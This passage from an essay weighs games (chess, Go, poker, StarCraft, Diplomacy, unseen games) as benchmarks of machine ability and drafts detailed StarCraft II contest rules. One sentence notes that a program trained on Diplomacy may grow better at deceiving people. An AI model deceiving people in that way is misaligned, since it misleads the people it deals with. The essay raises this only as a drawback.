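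A contest could also combine depth with novelty. Organisers could invent a game as rich as Go, give it to teams of people and to machines on the same day, and hold a tournament six months later. There would be no established experts, but the human teams would have had as much time for serious preparation as the machines. The main obstacle is that deep games are hard to invent, and nobody would know how deep this one was until the players had spent time on it.

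### Six candidates

Diplomacy deserves a place beside the usual candidates. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. No one can keep winning for long without allies, and no rule makes players keep their promises. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that combined a language model with strategic planning and played well against people in an online league.

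The table scores each candidate from 0 (fails the criterion) to 2 (meets it well). "Unseen games" means a private set of games like the one in ARC-AGI-3. The scores are rough judgements.

| Criterion | Chess | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Diplomacy | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many strong human players | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Result the public understands | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
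| Contest easy to fix in advance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No cheap route by one skill | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Demands shared with other work | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Graded score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Data and computing easy to limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Several entries are debatable. Poker loses a point for public understanding because luck decides so many hands that a reliable result takes thousands of them. StarCraft gets 1 for having no shortcut only if the organisers limit the machine's speed; otherwise it would get 0. Diplomacy gets 2 because a player has to plan and persuade, though a program with excellent tactics might do well enough with clumsy messages. Its graded score is a less reliable measure of skill than an Elo rating in chess, since one player's result depends on what the other six do to one another.

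The last row reflects that organisers can restrict computing power in any game but can't remove chess books from a language model's training data. Private games avoid that problem, but for a reader who thinks companies train heavily on imitations of them, the 2 should be a 1.

Every column adds up to 9 or 10, so the choice depends on the milestone's purpose. For informing the public, the first three rows matter most, and chess and Go get full marks on them while unseen games get 2 out of 6. For measuring general ability, the rows on narrow skill, unfamiliar rules and training limits matter most. Unseen games get 5 out of 6 on these, and chess gets 1.

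To choose a game for directing research, one might add up the rows on narrow skill, shared demands and graded scores. Diplomacy would then come first with 5, and Go second to last with 3. But work on Go led to methods that spread well beyond the game. This is a reason to distrust the row on shared demands, and perhaps any claim to know in advance which game will be good for research. One drawback of Diplomacy is that a program that gets better at it may also get better at deceiving people.

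### A specimen milestone for StarCraft

If the purpose is to find out whether a machine can beat StarCraft professionals by making better decisions rather than by acting faster, the following rules should let two judges agree on the result, even if they disagree on other questions.

1. The game is *StarCraft II*, one against one, at tournament speed, in the version current on the day the organisers announce the contest.
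2. The entrant hands over the finished program 30 days before the first game. It runs on one computer with one graphics card and no internet connection. It may go on learning from its own games, but no person may change it.
3. The program receives the picture and sound that a human player would get, with a delay of a quarter of a second. It acts through a simulated mouse and keyboard.
4. Every click, drag, key press and camera movement counts as one action. Software blocks any action beyond six in one second or 20 in five seconds.
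5. The organisers publish a list of 30 active professionals with the announcement, in the order of a public ranking. The eight highest who accept play ten games each, for a fee and a bonus for every win. If someone withdraws, the completed games stand and the next person on the list plays the rest.
6. Each professional may practise against the finished program for 20 hours beforehand and may watch recordings of all its games in the contest.
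7. The professionals choose their own race. The organisers draw the program's race by lot an hour before each game and tell both sides.
8. The first five games against each professional use current tournament maps. The last five use new maps, which both sides receive 24 hours earlier.
9. A side wins when the other concedes or has no buildings left. After 60 minutes, the side that has destroyed more units and buildings wins, and if the numbers are equal, they play again. If the program crashes, it loses. If the log shows a fault in any other equipment, they play again.
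10. The program meets the milestone if it wins at least 50 of the 80 games, including at least 20 of the 40 on new maps, by 31 December 2028. The organisers publish all recordings and logs, and the program's win rate whether it passes or not.

The threshold of 50 wins makes a lucky pass unlikely. A program exactly as good as its opponents would reach it about 2 percent of the time, and one with a 70 percent chance of winning each game would reach it about 94 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the games are independent. If one professional finds a weakness and uses it in every game, that assumption fails and the result becomes less certain.

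Twenty actions in five seconds is 240 per minute. In Korzekwa's recordings, professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. The limit is stricter than that comparison suggests, because a single order may take both a key press and a click. The per-second cap prevents the program from saving up actions for one burst, as the first AlphaStar could.

The tie-break follows McPheeters, who uses a similar rule for games between bots. Without a tie-break, a professional in a lost position could hide a building in a corner and wait for time to run out. The practice hours let people look for a weakness in the program and exploit it, a chance they never had against AlphaStar. The new maps make it harder for the program to rely on memorised plans.

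If a program has to play from the screen image, which AlphaStar never did, the contest is partly a test of vision. Canaan and colleagues warn that requiring this can distract from the decisions that make games interesting. An organiser who agrees could instead give the program data on the units within the camera's view, as long as they disclose this in the announcement.

A specialist system could meet this milestone and be unable to do anything else. To test general ability, the organisers could keep most of the rules and ask for the finished program before they name the game.
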